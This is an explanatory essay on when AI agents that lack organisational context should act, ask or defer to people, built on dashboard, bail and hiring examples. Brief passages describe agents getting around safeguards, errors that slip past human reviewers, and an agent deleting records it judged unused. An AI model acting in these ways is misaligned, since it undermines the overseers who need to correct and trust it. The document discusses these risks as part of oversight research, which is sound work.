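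One objection is that judges may care about more than misconduct before trial. A judge may have a good reason to release a parent when nobody else can look after the children, but the study counts that release as a mistake. Bail law in many places limits what judges may consider, which weakens the objection, but the choice of metric still affects who appears to be right.

The result may not hold everywhere either. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly determined whether the judge saw a risk score. Seeing the score did not make the decisions more accurate, but following it alone would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge. The score was simple, so the judge may have beaten it without knowing anything unusual. The two studies suggest that the value of an override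 depends heavily on the judge and the algorithm.

### When private knowledge helps

Employers face a similar choice when a manager disagrees with a job test. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced such a test for low-skilled service jobs. Managers could still hire a lower-scoring applicant over a higher-scoring one, but those who did so more often had hires who left sooner. If these managers had overruled the test because they knew something useful, their hires should have stayed longer.

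People can also feel that they have learned something when they have not. For *Belief in the Unstructured Interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) had students interview other students and predict their grades. Some interviewees secretly answered by a rule that made their answers effectively random. The interviewers did not notice and still felt they had got to know the person. They would have predicted grades better by ignoring the interview and using past grades.

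A broken leg, a fever and a promise to a regulator are all specific facts. A manager who remembers the promise can say who made it and what it covered. "Our customers are different" is also a claim to local knowledge, but it could support almost any metric, so an agent that receives this answer learns little except that the manager disagrees with it.

The fact also has to add enough to what the formula already uses to change the answer. A defendant's long criminal record is a specific fact, but it gives a judge no reason to overrule an algorithm that used the same record. A firm's promise to report repeat complaints changes the choice of dashboard, but a regulator's vague interest in good service might not, since faster replies are part of good service too.

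Somebody also needs to be able to check the fact or its consequences afterwards. Otherwise, people can't learn which of their exceptions were justified. A judge who wrongly detains a defendant may never find out, because a person in jail can't show that they would have behaved well if released. A maintainer who insists on an odd line of code can find out whether it's needed by removing it in a test. In the dashboard example, the head of compliance can look for the letter or ask the regulator.

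Asking a person is the way to check a claim about their preferences. An oncologist who says a violinist wouldn't want a drug that might numb the fingers could be mistaken, and can find out by asking the violinist. No later outcome can prove that the violinist was right to refuse the drug, because the choice depends on what the violinist values.

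## Supplying the context by asking, recording and remembering

Asking the violinist takes a minute, and the wrong drug could end a career, so the question is clearly worth asking. Most questions at work are harder to judge, because they interrupt somebody and many turn out to be unnecessary. A firm can also write facts down before anyone needs them, or let an agent remember what people have told it.

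### When a question is worth asking

An agent should ask when the value of the information is greater than the loss from interrupting someone. Suppose the firm loses 100 units of value if the support dashboard shows the wrong metric, and 10 if the agent asks a question. If the agent guesses that the metric should be reply time, it is wrong 30% of the time, so guessing loses 0.3 × 100 = 30 units on average. Asking loses only 10 if the answer identifies the right metric, so the agent should ask.

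More generally, let p be the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, L the loss from an error and c the loss from asking a question. The expected loss from guessing is p × L, so asking is better when p is above c/L. In the example that threshold is 10/100 = 10%, so the agent should go ahead without asking if its guess is less than 10% likely to be wrong.

This assumes that the person knows the answer and gives it. Suppose that, at a firm that made the promise, the person mentions it with probability r. The question then prevents a share r of the errors, so it is worth 30 × r, and r has to be above one third for the question to be worth asking. The head of compliance would always mention the promise, so asking them is worth 30. If the head of support would think of it one time in five, the same question is worth only 6, and the agent would do better to guess. The wording also affects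 r. "Have we promised anyone outside the firm anything about support?" is more likely to remind the head of support of the promise than "Which metric do you want?"

When one mistake is worse than the other, the agent may not need to ask, because it can make the safer choice. If the loss from leaving out reply time is only 10, picking repeat complaints gives an average loss of 7, which is less than the loss from asking.

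The agent can also carry on and state its assumption, for instance by writing "I have assumed that we have made no promises about support" at the top of the draft. Suppose changing the metric means a loss of 5 if the manager spots the mistake before publication. If the manager would spot it 90% of the time, the expected loss is 0.3 × (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100) = 4.35, so stating the assumption is better than asking. If the manager would spot it only half the time, the expected loss is 15.75 and asking is better. The two options are equally good when the manager catches about 70% of the mistakes.

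### An agent that underestimates the risk

These calculations use the true value of p, but an agent has only its own estimate. If it wrongly puts the risk at 2%, it expects a question to save 0.02 × 100 = 2, which isn't worth 10. It applies the rule correctly, doesn't ask, and loses 30 on average. An agent that has taken its own choice as evidence, like the model in the box game, may put the risk at zero, and would then never ask, even if the 10 were much smaller.

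The firm can make this estimate itself instead of leaving it to the agent. If managers know that about three in ten past dashboards had the wrong metric, they can require the agent to ask before choosing one. Over 100 such requests, asking would cost 1,000 and guessing would cost 3,000. But if only 2% of guesses are wrong, the firm would spend 1,000 on questions to prevent losses of 200. The firm therefore has to count the errors, and it will count too few if it seldom discovers that a metric was wrong.

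A broad question can be worth asking even when no specific question is, and it can bring up facts the agent hasn't thought of. Suppose each of 20 unrelated facts has a 2% chance of making the agent's answer wrong. None of them reaches the 10% threshold, but the chance that at least one matters is 1 − 0.98^20 = 33%. "Is there anything about this dashboard that I wouldn't find in the files?" is then worth asking if the person would mention the relevant fact at least 30% of the time.

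### What developers tell models to do

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to what people intend. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives one of the new examples. A model that helps someone compare job offers may use a priority they mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows the assumption and lets them correct it.

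Under the changes described in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model given an ambiguous request should try to cover the likely meanings, and otherwise seek clarification or offer a safer alternative. OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

In another new example, a user asks for chicken pad thai from anywhere nearby. The user hasn't mentioned an allergy, but an old order confirmation email mentions a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to find a restaurant and then ask whether to add a note about the allergy. It considers both ignoring the email and adding the note without asking to be mistakes. thezvi finds the example odd, since pad thai normally comes with peanuts, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. Here the model only has to notice the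 decisive fact in its input. The dashboard example is harder because no old email mentions the promise.

According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI suggests that developers prompt the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and keep working. The model should stop to ask only if the scope of the task changes a lot, if it is blocked, or if the user has to make a decision, and it should check before doing anything irreversible or destructive. The guidance is partly meant to reduce pauses, because GPT-6.2 Astra may otherwise propose a next step and wait.

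This is sensible for a draft dashboard, since anyone can change a draft. But the request looks complete and nothing blocks the agent, so it would probably not ask. Stating assumptions helps only if the agent states the right one. "I have assumed you want quarterly figures" would not remind anybody of the regulator.

The same guide describes a tool that lets the model ask a question and continue with any work that doesn't depend on the answer, which reduces the time the agent spends waiting. If the agent's waiting accounts for 7 of the 10 units and the manager's time for the other 3, eliminating the wait would lower the threshold for asking from 10% to 3%. Developers have to build the tool into their own apps, so whether an agent can do this depends on its harness.

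An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), told the model to assume that users have goals like those of "an average, reasonable human being" and to avoid trivial questions. This prevents many interruptions, but it fails at a firm that has made an unusual promise. OpenAI also had a good reason to limit questions, because users who have to confirm every small step may start approving everything automatically.

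Its remedy was to agree in advance on what the model may do, what it may spend and when it must pause. Before booking a business trip to London, for example, the model lists the dates, the hotel area, a $4,000 budget and its assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights, then asks once whether this is right. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes the same trip in the current version. A list like this lets the user correct several assumptions with only one interruption.

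Anthropic calls its equivalent document a constitution, and thezvi describes it as relying less on rules of this kind and more on character and virtue. Neither document guarantees the behaviour it describes, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

### How often Claude Code asks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in 500,000 sessions of ordinary use, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The table gives the most common reasons for stopping and for interrupting, as classified by Claude.

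| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose between options | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical facts it lacked | 32% |
| To get test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was stuck, slow or doing too much | 17% |
| To find out what an unclear request meant | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for login details or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
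| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Users interrupted between 5% and 9% of turns, depending on their experience. If about a third of those interruptions supplied context or corrections, users did so in roughly 2% to 3% of turns. That estimate will include some corrections of mistakes caused by a lack of skill rather than missing context, but it excludes cases where nobody noticed that context was missing.

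Anthropic takes the rise in questions on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some idea of its own uncertainty, but cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Complexity is also a poor guide to missing context. "Choose the metric for the dashboard" is a simple request that can depend on missing context, but an agent that asks questions only on complex tasks would not ask about it.

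Experienced users let Claude Code run without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they also interrupted it more often. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work, which suits an agent that states its assumptions and carries on. However, programmers can test the agent's work, while a manager looking at a chart of reply times gets no error message if the chart rests on a wrong assumption.

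### Training models to ask

Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks and encourages other developers to do the same. The study doesn't compare Claude with a version that lacked this training, so it can't show how many of Claude's questions result from the training.

Scoring 100 practice tasks with the same penalties as before shows what the training would have to reward. Fifty of the tasks are like the dashboard, and the other 50 have no missing context.

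| What the model does | Total loss |
|---|---|
| Never asks | 50 × 30 = 1,500 |
| Always asks | 100 × 10 = 1,000 |
| Asks only about the incomplete tasks | 50 × 10 = 500 |

The scoring favours a model that can tell the two kinds of task apart. If questions carried no penalty, a model could score just as well by asking about everything, without learning the difference.

The harder problem is choosing the practice tasks. A model that practises on requests with an obviously missing detail, such as a file name, may learn to look for that kind of gap, and the dashboard request doesn't have one. The model also learns how often a fact is missing in the practice tasks, which may differ from how often it is missing at a particular firm. The behaviour may also be fragile. Moon's model, trained to decline questions it was likely to get wrong, went back to answering nearly all of them when the prompt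 asked for a short reply.

### Writing the context down

If a firm writes the promise down once, every later agent can look it up instead of asking. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared store of such facts for all of a company's agents. Its example is an agent deciding what to do with an invoice that doesn't match the order. The researchers work at SAP Signavio, part of the business-software company SAP.

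The rules for this decision are in several places. An operating procedure lets the agent accept price differences below €250 from preferred suppliers. A procurement policy requires anything involving medical equipment to go to compliance, whatever the amount. According to an internal help article, the responsible specialist at one subsidiary depends on the plant, not the product type. An agent that finds only the operating procedure will pay invoices it should have forwarded.

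Kirchdorfer and colleagues would break all such documents into separate rules, each with the same fixed set of parts. An entry for the dashboard might look like this.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Metric for support reports |
| Source | Letter to the regulator, held by the head of compliance |
| When it applies | Any report on the support team's performance |
| What to do | Show the number of repeat complaints |
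| Purpose | The firm promised the regulator to reduce them |

If the €250 limit falls to €100, somebody changes one entry and every agent follows the new limit. A recorded source lets a reader check whether a rule is still in force. A recorded purpose would have explained the 48-hour invoice delay, so an agent could tell when to remove the delay. Each rule has a human owner who approves changes, because one wrong entry would mislead every agent that reads it.

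Kirchdorfer and colleagues consider the main problem to be converting knowledge that companies already have into a form that agents can use. They are right about the invoices, where every rule is in some document, but if nobody wrote down the promise, there is no document to convert.

Writing more down doesn't always help either. Bakal cites conflicting studies of the instruction files that programmers leave in a project for coding agents. In one, the files cut running time by 28%. In another, they lowered the share of tasks that agents completed and raised costs by more than 20%. Bakal's explanation is that unstructured files do harm, so Yahoo, where Bakal works, recorded its knowledge as 87 short "skills", each covering one procedure with its tools and limits. In a survey, 67 engineers there reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week. That figure is based on their own estimates, and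 it doesn't separate the benefit of recording facts that only Yahoo's staff knew from the benefit of instructions an agent could have worked out. Files may also do harm by repeating what the agent would have found anyway, in which case a firm should write down only the facts that an outsider couldn't find.

### Why people leave facts out

The person who writes a note spends time now, while any benefit goes to somebody else later. Suppose a note takes 10 minutes to write and has a 5% chance of preventing an error that would take 100 minutes to fix. It saves 5 minutes on average, so leaving it unwritten is reasonable, and the same is true of hundreds of other notes. But one of those unwritten notes will be the one about the promise to the regulator. Storing the answers to questions takes less time than writing everything down in advance, because it covers only information that somebody is known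 to need.

Directories of who knows what have the same problem. Sundaresan describes how people stop updating them when they get busy, until nobody trusts them. Software can instead infer from emails and documents who is likely to know something. This doesn't capture what the person knows, but an agent choosing between the head of compliance and the head of support only needs to know whom to ask.

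Other facts go unrecorded because everyone on the team already knows them. If everyone on the support team has seen repeat complaints for years, writing a note about them would seem pointless. When people do write things down, they use their own team's words. Sundaresan points out that departments coin different names for the same thing, so a search can fail even though the document exists. For example, compliance might have filed the promise under "recontact undertaking".

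Some people deliberately withhold what they know. Sundaresan lists several reasons, including competition with colleagues, a feeling of owning the knowledge, and hostile treatment at work. For example, a head of support who is respected as the one person who understands the regulator has little to gain from adding that knowledge to a shared memory.

Some facts don't belong in a shared memory at all. In one of the Model Spec examples that Clubic describes, a user who has told ChatGPT about a pregnancy asks it to write to colleagues about changing the restaurant. The model should mention dietary restrictions and leave out the pregnancy. This requires more discretion than a fixed barrier like the one between Team Agent's private and group chats, and it lets the model use the private fact when writing the message. Keeping the pregnancy out of shared memory also means that another agent asked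 to plan the next team lunch would start without that fact.

Sundaresan suspects that a central store discourages contributions because it makes them visible to management, but the evidence is mixed. In a study of military officers, close monitoring by superiors reduced knowledge sharing. A 2026 study found that people shared more when monitoring was meant to help them develop, and that monitoring meant to deter them had no clear effect.

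### Learning from corrections

An agent with a memory can pick up facts that nobody would write down. If the manager replaces reply time with repeat complaints on one dashboard and mentions the regulator, the agent can remember both and get the next dashboard right.

Memory also makes questions more valuable. Suppose the agent will produce four dashboards and nobody would otherwise notice the wrong metric. One stored answer then prevents an expected loss of 4 × 30 = 120 for the same cost of 10, and the threshold for asking falls from 10% to 2.5%. (The agent that puts the risk at 2% still won't ask.)

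Agents learn fastest from corrections when the work repeats and errors show quickly. A purchasing department may correct the same invoice mismatch every week, and Kirchdorfer and colleagues suggest treating such repeated corrections as candidates for a new rule, which a person then approves. People can correct a quarterly dashboard at most four times a year, and corrections to a one-time decision, such as which office to close, come too late to help.

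The agent also has to work out how far a correction applies. If the manager changes the metric from reply time to repeat complaints without explaining, the agent could conclude that this manager prefers the new metric, that all reports should use it, or that reply time was the wrong metric only for this quarter. In OpenAI's example, a user has told the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse. If the user later asks for a chocolate cake, the model should check that they mean to make an exception, but it should order cupcakes for their child's class without asking. A model that remembered only "no sweets" would handle the cupcake order wrongly, because the instruction was about impulse purchases.

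Many corrections never reach the agent. In Anthropic's study, some users interrupted Claude Code because they wanted to take the next step themselves. If a manager takes over the dashboard and changes the metric without telling the agent, this quarter's version is fixed, but the agent may pick reply time again next quarter.

Sundaresan proposes letting employees' assistants consult one another's memories. For example, if Alice is stuck on a login problem that Bob solved three months ago with his own assistant, her assistant can find Bob's reasoning and credit him without interrupting him. Such a query takes almost no effort, so it would be worth making even when the assistant is very unlikely to make a mistake without it. The method works only if Bob explained his reasoning to his assistant at the time. Sundaresan has built a prototype but has not yet measured whether it helps a company.

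### The context overhang

The machine-learning researcher Samuel Albanie has argued that agents lack much of the context they need only because nobody has given it to them yet. He calls this the "context overhang". In a comment on METR's 2025 paper about time horizons, he based the argument on its finding that maintainers fixed issues much faster than contractors. He attributes most of that advantage to what the maintainers had already learned about the code and its history.

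A new employee gets access to chats, emails, plans, meeting transcripts and old bug reports, and needs months to absorb them. An AI model could read them far faster, but the agents METR tested did not have them. Albanie attributes this to companies storing the material in forms made for people and to the security risks of opening it up. He expects companies to overcome both problems because doing so would be profitable. Agents would then gain most of what people gain from settling into a job, and perhaps more, since no employee can know 10,000 emails and 100,000 chat threads. He predicts that time horizons will rise sharply, then grow more slowly once agents have the most useful material.

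A prediction market on the next doubling of the time horizon later resolved "yes", after METR tested OpenAI's model o3. This is weak support for the overhang, because METR's trend comes from tasks chosen to need little context, so agents could have improved on them without being given more context.

The argument is stronger for some missing facts than for others. The table applies it to the promise in each place the promise might be, and adds the case of a letter that the agent isn't allowed to open.

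| Where the promise is | Would more access supply it? |
|---|---|
| In a folder the agent can open | No, the agent already has access and needs to search |
| In a folder the agent can't open | Yes |
| In the memory of the head of compliance | Only if a recording or message mentions it |
| In a habit the head of support has never put into words | Perhaps partly, if past work shows the habit |
| Nowhere, because the firm hasn't settled what it promised | No |

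Recorded information that an agent lacks permission to open is the overhang in the strict sense, and it may be a large share of what agents lack at work. But giving an agent access doesn't ensure that it uses what it can read. Google's Team Agent had much of the access that Albanie had in mind, and it still treated a vice-president as someone who fixes bugs. Access can also change what people write. Some of the teams using Team Agent moved their conversations about hiring to places it couldn't read.

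Albanie is probably right that commercial pressure will eventually lead firms to give agents access to most folders. Letters to a regulator are likely to be among the last, because they are confidential and few agents need them. Without opening that folder, the head of compliance could put one sentence about repeat complaints where the dashboard agent will read it, but somebody would first have to tell them that an agent is now choosing the metric.

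## Should these tasks be kept out of automation?

Perhaps the firm shouldn't let an agent choose the metric at all. Some writers argue that certain decisions belong to people, however good machines become. A more common view is that an agent can prepare the options if a person makes the decision. A firm could also judge each case by how serious a mistake would be, instead of ruling out whole kinds of task.

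### Arguments for exclusion

The best-known argument comes from Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s. In a 1976 book, he distinguished deciding from choosing. According to Just Tech's short summary of the book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he saw deciding as a calculation that somebody could eventually program, while choosing takes judgment.

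*The Limits of Computation*, a study of Weizenbaum's work, quotes him as accepting that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and may get some of them right. He still thought they "ought not be given such tasks" because they would reach their answers "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He had also warned in 1972 that nobody is responsible for a machine's output, so people have no basis for challenging it.

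Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that only human judgment can meaningfully provide individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) describes the underlying belief that people deserve to be treated as unique individuals. An AI model learns from other cases, so it generalises by design. If most patients accept a drug that carries a small risk of numb fingers, the model will tend to recommend it to a violinist too.

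Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, object to full autonomy rather than to the automation of particular tasks. Their five-level scale runs from a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next to a fully autonomous one that writes and runs new code beyond any limits its developers set. They examined the benefits and risks for values such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and concluded that the risks to people grow as people give up control. For example, errors build up over many steps, and an agent that can write its own code may find a way around a safeguard. They found no clear benefit of full autonomy and prefer systems that leave people some control. They argue that people should keep some control even over a system that could compensate for human error or help solve problems such as climate change, as supporters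 of full autonomy hope it could.

### Knowledge and authority

An agent may be unsuited to a decision because it can't know the fact the decision depends on, or because it has no authority to decide. Arguments for keeping these tasks out of automation often combine the two objections, but each objection needs a different answer.

Better information can answer the objection that the agent doesn't know enough. If somebody tells the agent about the promise to the regulator, or notes in the violinist's medical file that numb fingers are an unacceptable risk, the agent has the fact it lacked. But knowing what the violinist wants doesn't entitle the agent to consent to the treatment. And if the firm never decided what it meant by "better service", an agent that has read all the firm's documents still has no right to decide for it.

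In November 2026 the European Parliament voted 405 to 133 for a resolution that AI should not replace human political responsibility or lead to purely automated political decisions. The members did not object to AI doing the work behind those decisions. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports that they thought AI could help to simplify and evaluate laws.

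However, people can often delegate authority. The head of support could tell an agent to pick whichever metric it thinks best and take responsibility for the result, as managers do with junior staff. That would address Weizenbaum's worry about responsibility, provided the head can explain the choice to anyone who challenges it. Other decisions, such as a judge's sentence or a member of parliament's vote, can't be delegated even to another person. One test is whether the person could hand the decision to a human colleague. If they couldn't, giving an agent more information won't make the decision suitable for it.

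Weizenbaum would have rejected the comparison with a colleague. He thought computers would always lack human qualities such as compassion and wisdom, so people should not delegate important choices to them, even willingly. Evidence that a computer is accurate can't refute that view, because he accepted that it might be right.

Individual justice is a weak reason to keep the dashboard out of automation, since choosing a metric isn't a judgment on a person. It matters more in hiring, lending and sentencing. Even there, Binns acknowledges that it has to coexist with consistency and non-discrimination, and that organisations may apply human judgment unevenly. For example, if a bank's staff can reconsider a refused loan only when the customer complains, customers who lack the confidence to complain are left with the formula's decision. Human review may not improve the decision either, as the studies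 of bail judges showed.

Mitchell and colleagues' scale doesn't identify the tasks that depend on missing context. A program that only lets a model choose between "reply time" and "repeat complaints" is on the second-lowest level, yet it would be wrong in three firms out of ten. An agent that writes its own code to tidy a spreadsheet is near the top and may have every fact it needs. The scale is a better guide to how far a mistake can spread. The simple program can only produce the wrong chart, while an agent that can run any code could also delete the log of repeat complaints because it seemed unused.

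### Leaving the decision to a person

*Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) describes a broad consensus that human supervision is key to sound automated decisions. In this approach, the agent does what it is good at, such as reading thousands of tickets and calculating what each metric would have shown in past quarters. A person then supplies the missing fact and the authority to decide. To keep the number of decisions manageable, the firm sorts tasks by how much a mistake would matter and whether anyone could undo it, and sends only the serious ones to a person.

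Mitchell and colleagues give an example of how valuable a person with a second source of information can be. In 1980, computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the false alarm only because they could compare different warning systems. Somebody whose only job was to approve the first system's report would have had no reason to doubt it.

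Even a reviewer who has other information may not use it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion despite signs that it is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people are more likely to trust a system wrongly when it is usually right. If 98 of 100 drafts are fine, a reviewer who reads them all carefully finds two problems, and may reasonably start to wonder whether the reading is worth it.

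Suppose agents prepare dashboards for 1,000 firms and recommend reply time to all of them, which is wrong for the 300 that made the promise. The table shows how many errors remain after different reviewers approve the dashboards, assuming nobody falsely remembers a promise.

| Reviewer at each firm | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know about the promise | 0 | 300 |
| Knows, but reads only one draft in ten | 30 | 270 |
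| Knows and reads every draft, but connects the promise with the dashboard one time in five | 60 | 240 |
| Knows, reads every draft and always makes the connection | 300 | 0 |

In the first row, the firms pay for 1,000 reviews and get nothing for them. They may be worse off than without the reviews, because a manager's approval makes a dashboard look checked.

Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* argues that people cannot review decisions as fast as machines make them, and that an organisation with enough conscientious reviewers would not need the automation. That goes too far for tasks where checking is quicker than doing, such as programming, where a test can run in seconds on code that would have taken a day to write. The argument works better for tasks that depend on missing context. To check the metric properly, the reviewer has to remember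 or look up what the firm promised, which is also the hard part of choosing the metric.

The agent also decides which options the reviewer sees. If it offers reply time, customer satisfaction and the number of tickets closed, a busy manager will probably pick one of the three and never consider repeat complaints. It would be better for the agent to ask the manager what the firm has promised before showing any recommendation, because the manager would have to try to remember the answer instead of approving a draft without thinking. The firm can also check how carefully its reviewers read by occasionally sending them a draft with a mistake they should catch.

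### Arguments against a fixed list

One objection to permanently banning agents from tasks such as choosing metrics, as a cautious firm might, is that the missing facts can be supplied later. If the head of compliance writes the promise down, the accuracy ceiling for the dashboard rises to 100%, but the ban still applies. New employees lack the same context, as Bakal observed of engineers who have just joined a company, but firms tell them whom to ask rather than forbidding them to choose a metric. A ban also leaves the decision to people, whose discretion is often worse than a formula.

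Such a list also groups tasks that have little in common. For example, "choosing metrics" covers choosing both the figures for a chart on the office wall and the figures that decide who gets a bonus.

A list of tasks to keep out of automation may not suit the next generation of models. If a firm banned agents from a task in the spring because they did it badly, it would have to test them again by the autumn to know whether the ban still made sense. New models don't change who has the authority to make a decision, so a rule that only a judge may pass sentence will last longer than a rule based on what agents do badly.

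The comparison with new employees has limits. Newcomers know they are new, and so do their colleagues, who tend to volunteer background about the firm. Nobody does this for a program that has been running for months. Newcomers at different firms also make different mistakes, whereas many firms may use the same model. If that model defaults to reply time, every firm that made the promise gets the same error in the same quarter, and comparing dashboards with competitors won't reveal it.

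If the agent judges case by case, its decision also depends on its estimate of what it doesn't know, which may be badly wrong. A fixed rule works even when the agent sees nothing unusual. Firms could keep that advantage by prohibiting specific actions instead of whole kinds of task. Rules such as "never send anything to a regulator" or "never delete a customer's records" are easy to enforce by leaving the tool out of the agent's harness, and the agent can still help with the work leading up to that action.

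### A delegation rule with numbers

The rule for asking can include a third option, in which a person takes over the decision, spends time worth h on it, and gets it wrong with probability e. As before, p is the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, L the loss from an error, c the loss from asking, and r the probability that the person asked mentions the decisive fact. The expected losses are

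agent acts: p × L

agent asks: c + p × (1 − r) × L

person decides: h + e × L.

Suppose p is 30%, a question costs 10, and the person who answers it from memory mentions the promise four times out of five. The agent still gets 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of cases wrong after asking. Having somebody search the letters and make the decision instead costs 40 and leaves a 2% chance of error.

The table applies this to two tasks. One is a draft dashboard that stays inside the firm, where someone notices and fixes a wrong metric within days, so a mistake loses only 20. The other is a formal report to the regulator, which the firm can't withdraw and where a mistake loses 1,000.

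| | Draft dashboard (reversible) | Report to the regulator (irreversible) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | 0.3 × 20 = **6** | 0.3 × 1,000 = 300 |
| Agent asks | 10 + 0.06 × 20 = 11.2 | 10 + 0.06 × 1,000 = 70 |
| Person decides | 40 + 0.02 × 20 = 40.4 | 40 + 0.02 × 1,000 = **60** |

The agent should go ahead with the draft but leave the report to a person, even though it lacks the same fact in both tasks. With these figures, acting is best if L, the loss from a mistake, is less than about 42, asking is best between 42 and 750, and a person should decide above 750. The agent should therefore ask about the dashboard in the earlier example, where a mistake loses 100.

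The advantage of leaving the report to a person depends on the person. If the head of support decides from memory, and would remember the promise only one time in five, the chance of error is 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%. The expected loss is then 40 + 240 = 280, which is hardly better than letting the agent act and four times as bad as having it ask somebody with a better memory. If a manager spends 5 on a quick look and approves whatever the agent proposes, the expected loss is 305, which is worse than with no review.

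A firm can usually estimate L better than the agent can estimate p. People can tell that a report to a regulator is serious without knowing which fact is missing from it. An agent that underestimates p may send the report without asking, and the coding agents that Ji and colleagues tested were hardly more cautious when a mistake would spread to a shared system. So the firm should set the limits according to the stakes and build them into the harness, rather than rely on the agent to judge the danger.

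The stakes of a task can also depend on missing context. The line of code that delays one customer's invoices by 48 hours may have been a concession that ended a dispute. If so, deleting it could restart the dispute, and restoring the line wouldn't end it again. A firm that sorts tasks by what the agent does to a file would wrongly class this deletion as easy to undo, because anyone can restore the line in seconds. The firm should therefore ask who outside it would notice the change, and treat anything that reaches a customer, a regulator or a patient as hard to undo.

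The formulas also apply only if there is a right answer. If the firm hasn't decided what it promised, p and e have no meaning, and someone with the authority to decide must do so, whatever it costs.

### Priorities in alignment research

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. One plan for keeping much more powerful systems safe is to have AI agents do a growing share of this research. Researchers disagree about whether agents should ever choose which research directions get staff and computing time.

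*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) divides alignment research into four categories. Agents were already taking over well-specified technical tasks, such as running a set of tests on a new model, and in March 2026 Africa expected them to do nearly all of these within 6 to 12 months. Open-ended technical work, such as finding a new proof strategy, would be automated more slowly. People would still be the ones turning vague worries into precise questions for at least 18 months, using AI to brainstorm. Africa suspects that strategic judgment, including decisions about what the field should work on, will be "the last thing to be automated", because it combines technical, empirical, philosophical and institutional knowledge.

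The evidence for that forecast is thin, as Africa admits, and consists mostly of the absence of claims that AI can do such work. Africa also suggests that models might be able to reach good research taste through reasoning and search, in which case progress could be sudden. One person Africa consulted thought that people might have no better ideas than AI by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's November tests give that guess little support, since the best models still reused existing ideas and had trouble picking out the main findings.

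Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are less confident in people. Their paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, concerns what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Examples include steering a body of research and dividing resources between directions. To illustrate flawed judgment, they note that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, in the luminiferous aether, a substance that supposedly carried light waves.

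Physicists corrected the mistake because later experiments exposed it. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment research can rely on being corrected in this way. If researchers wrongly conclude that a new AI system is safe, its developer may release it before anyone discovers the error.

They also expect agents' mistakes to be harder to spot than people's. Developers train agents on human approval, so the errors that survive tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents that share a model and training data may also make the same mistake many times. Suppose ten studies support the claim that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2^10, about one in ten million. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, the chance is 20%. An agent that sets priorities could cause this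 without making any visible mistake, by funding ten studies that suit its own way of thinking.

Choosing a metric has similar effects. People currently define most of the metrics that research agents try to improve, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually propose their own. A flaw in such a metric would affect all later research that uses it.

Even so, they don't conclude that people should always do these tasks themselves. In their sketch of a later stage of automation, people still decide how to allocate resources, much as a funding body does, but agents make many of the other difficult judgments. They therefore want researchers to find ways to train agents to do such tasks reliably. Two possible approaches both have unsolved problems. One is to train agents on similar tasks that are easier to check and hope the skill carries over. The other is to split a judgment into parts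 that people can assess.

Much of this dispute is about tasks that are hard to check, which is a different problem from missing context. Africa likewise lists "can you cheaply verify the output" and "is the task well specified" as separate factors in how soon AI will take over a task. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Everything needed is in the input** | Proving a lemma when the strategy is clear | Judging whether an experiment shows that a model is honest |
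| **Missing context** | Choosing a metric for a manager who remembers the promise | Choosing which research directions a laboratory should fund |

The manager sees at once that reply time is the wrong measure and can correct it in one sentence. No single sentence would settle what the experiment on honesty shows. Two able strangers with all the data could still disagree about it, and so could two people who had worked at the laboratory for ten years.

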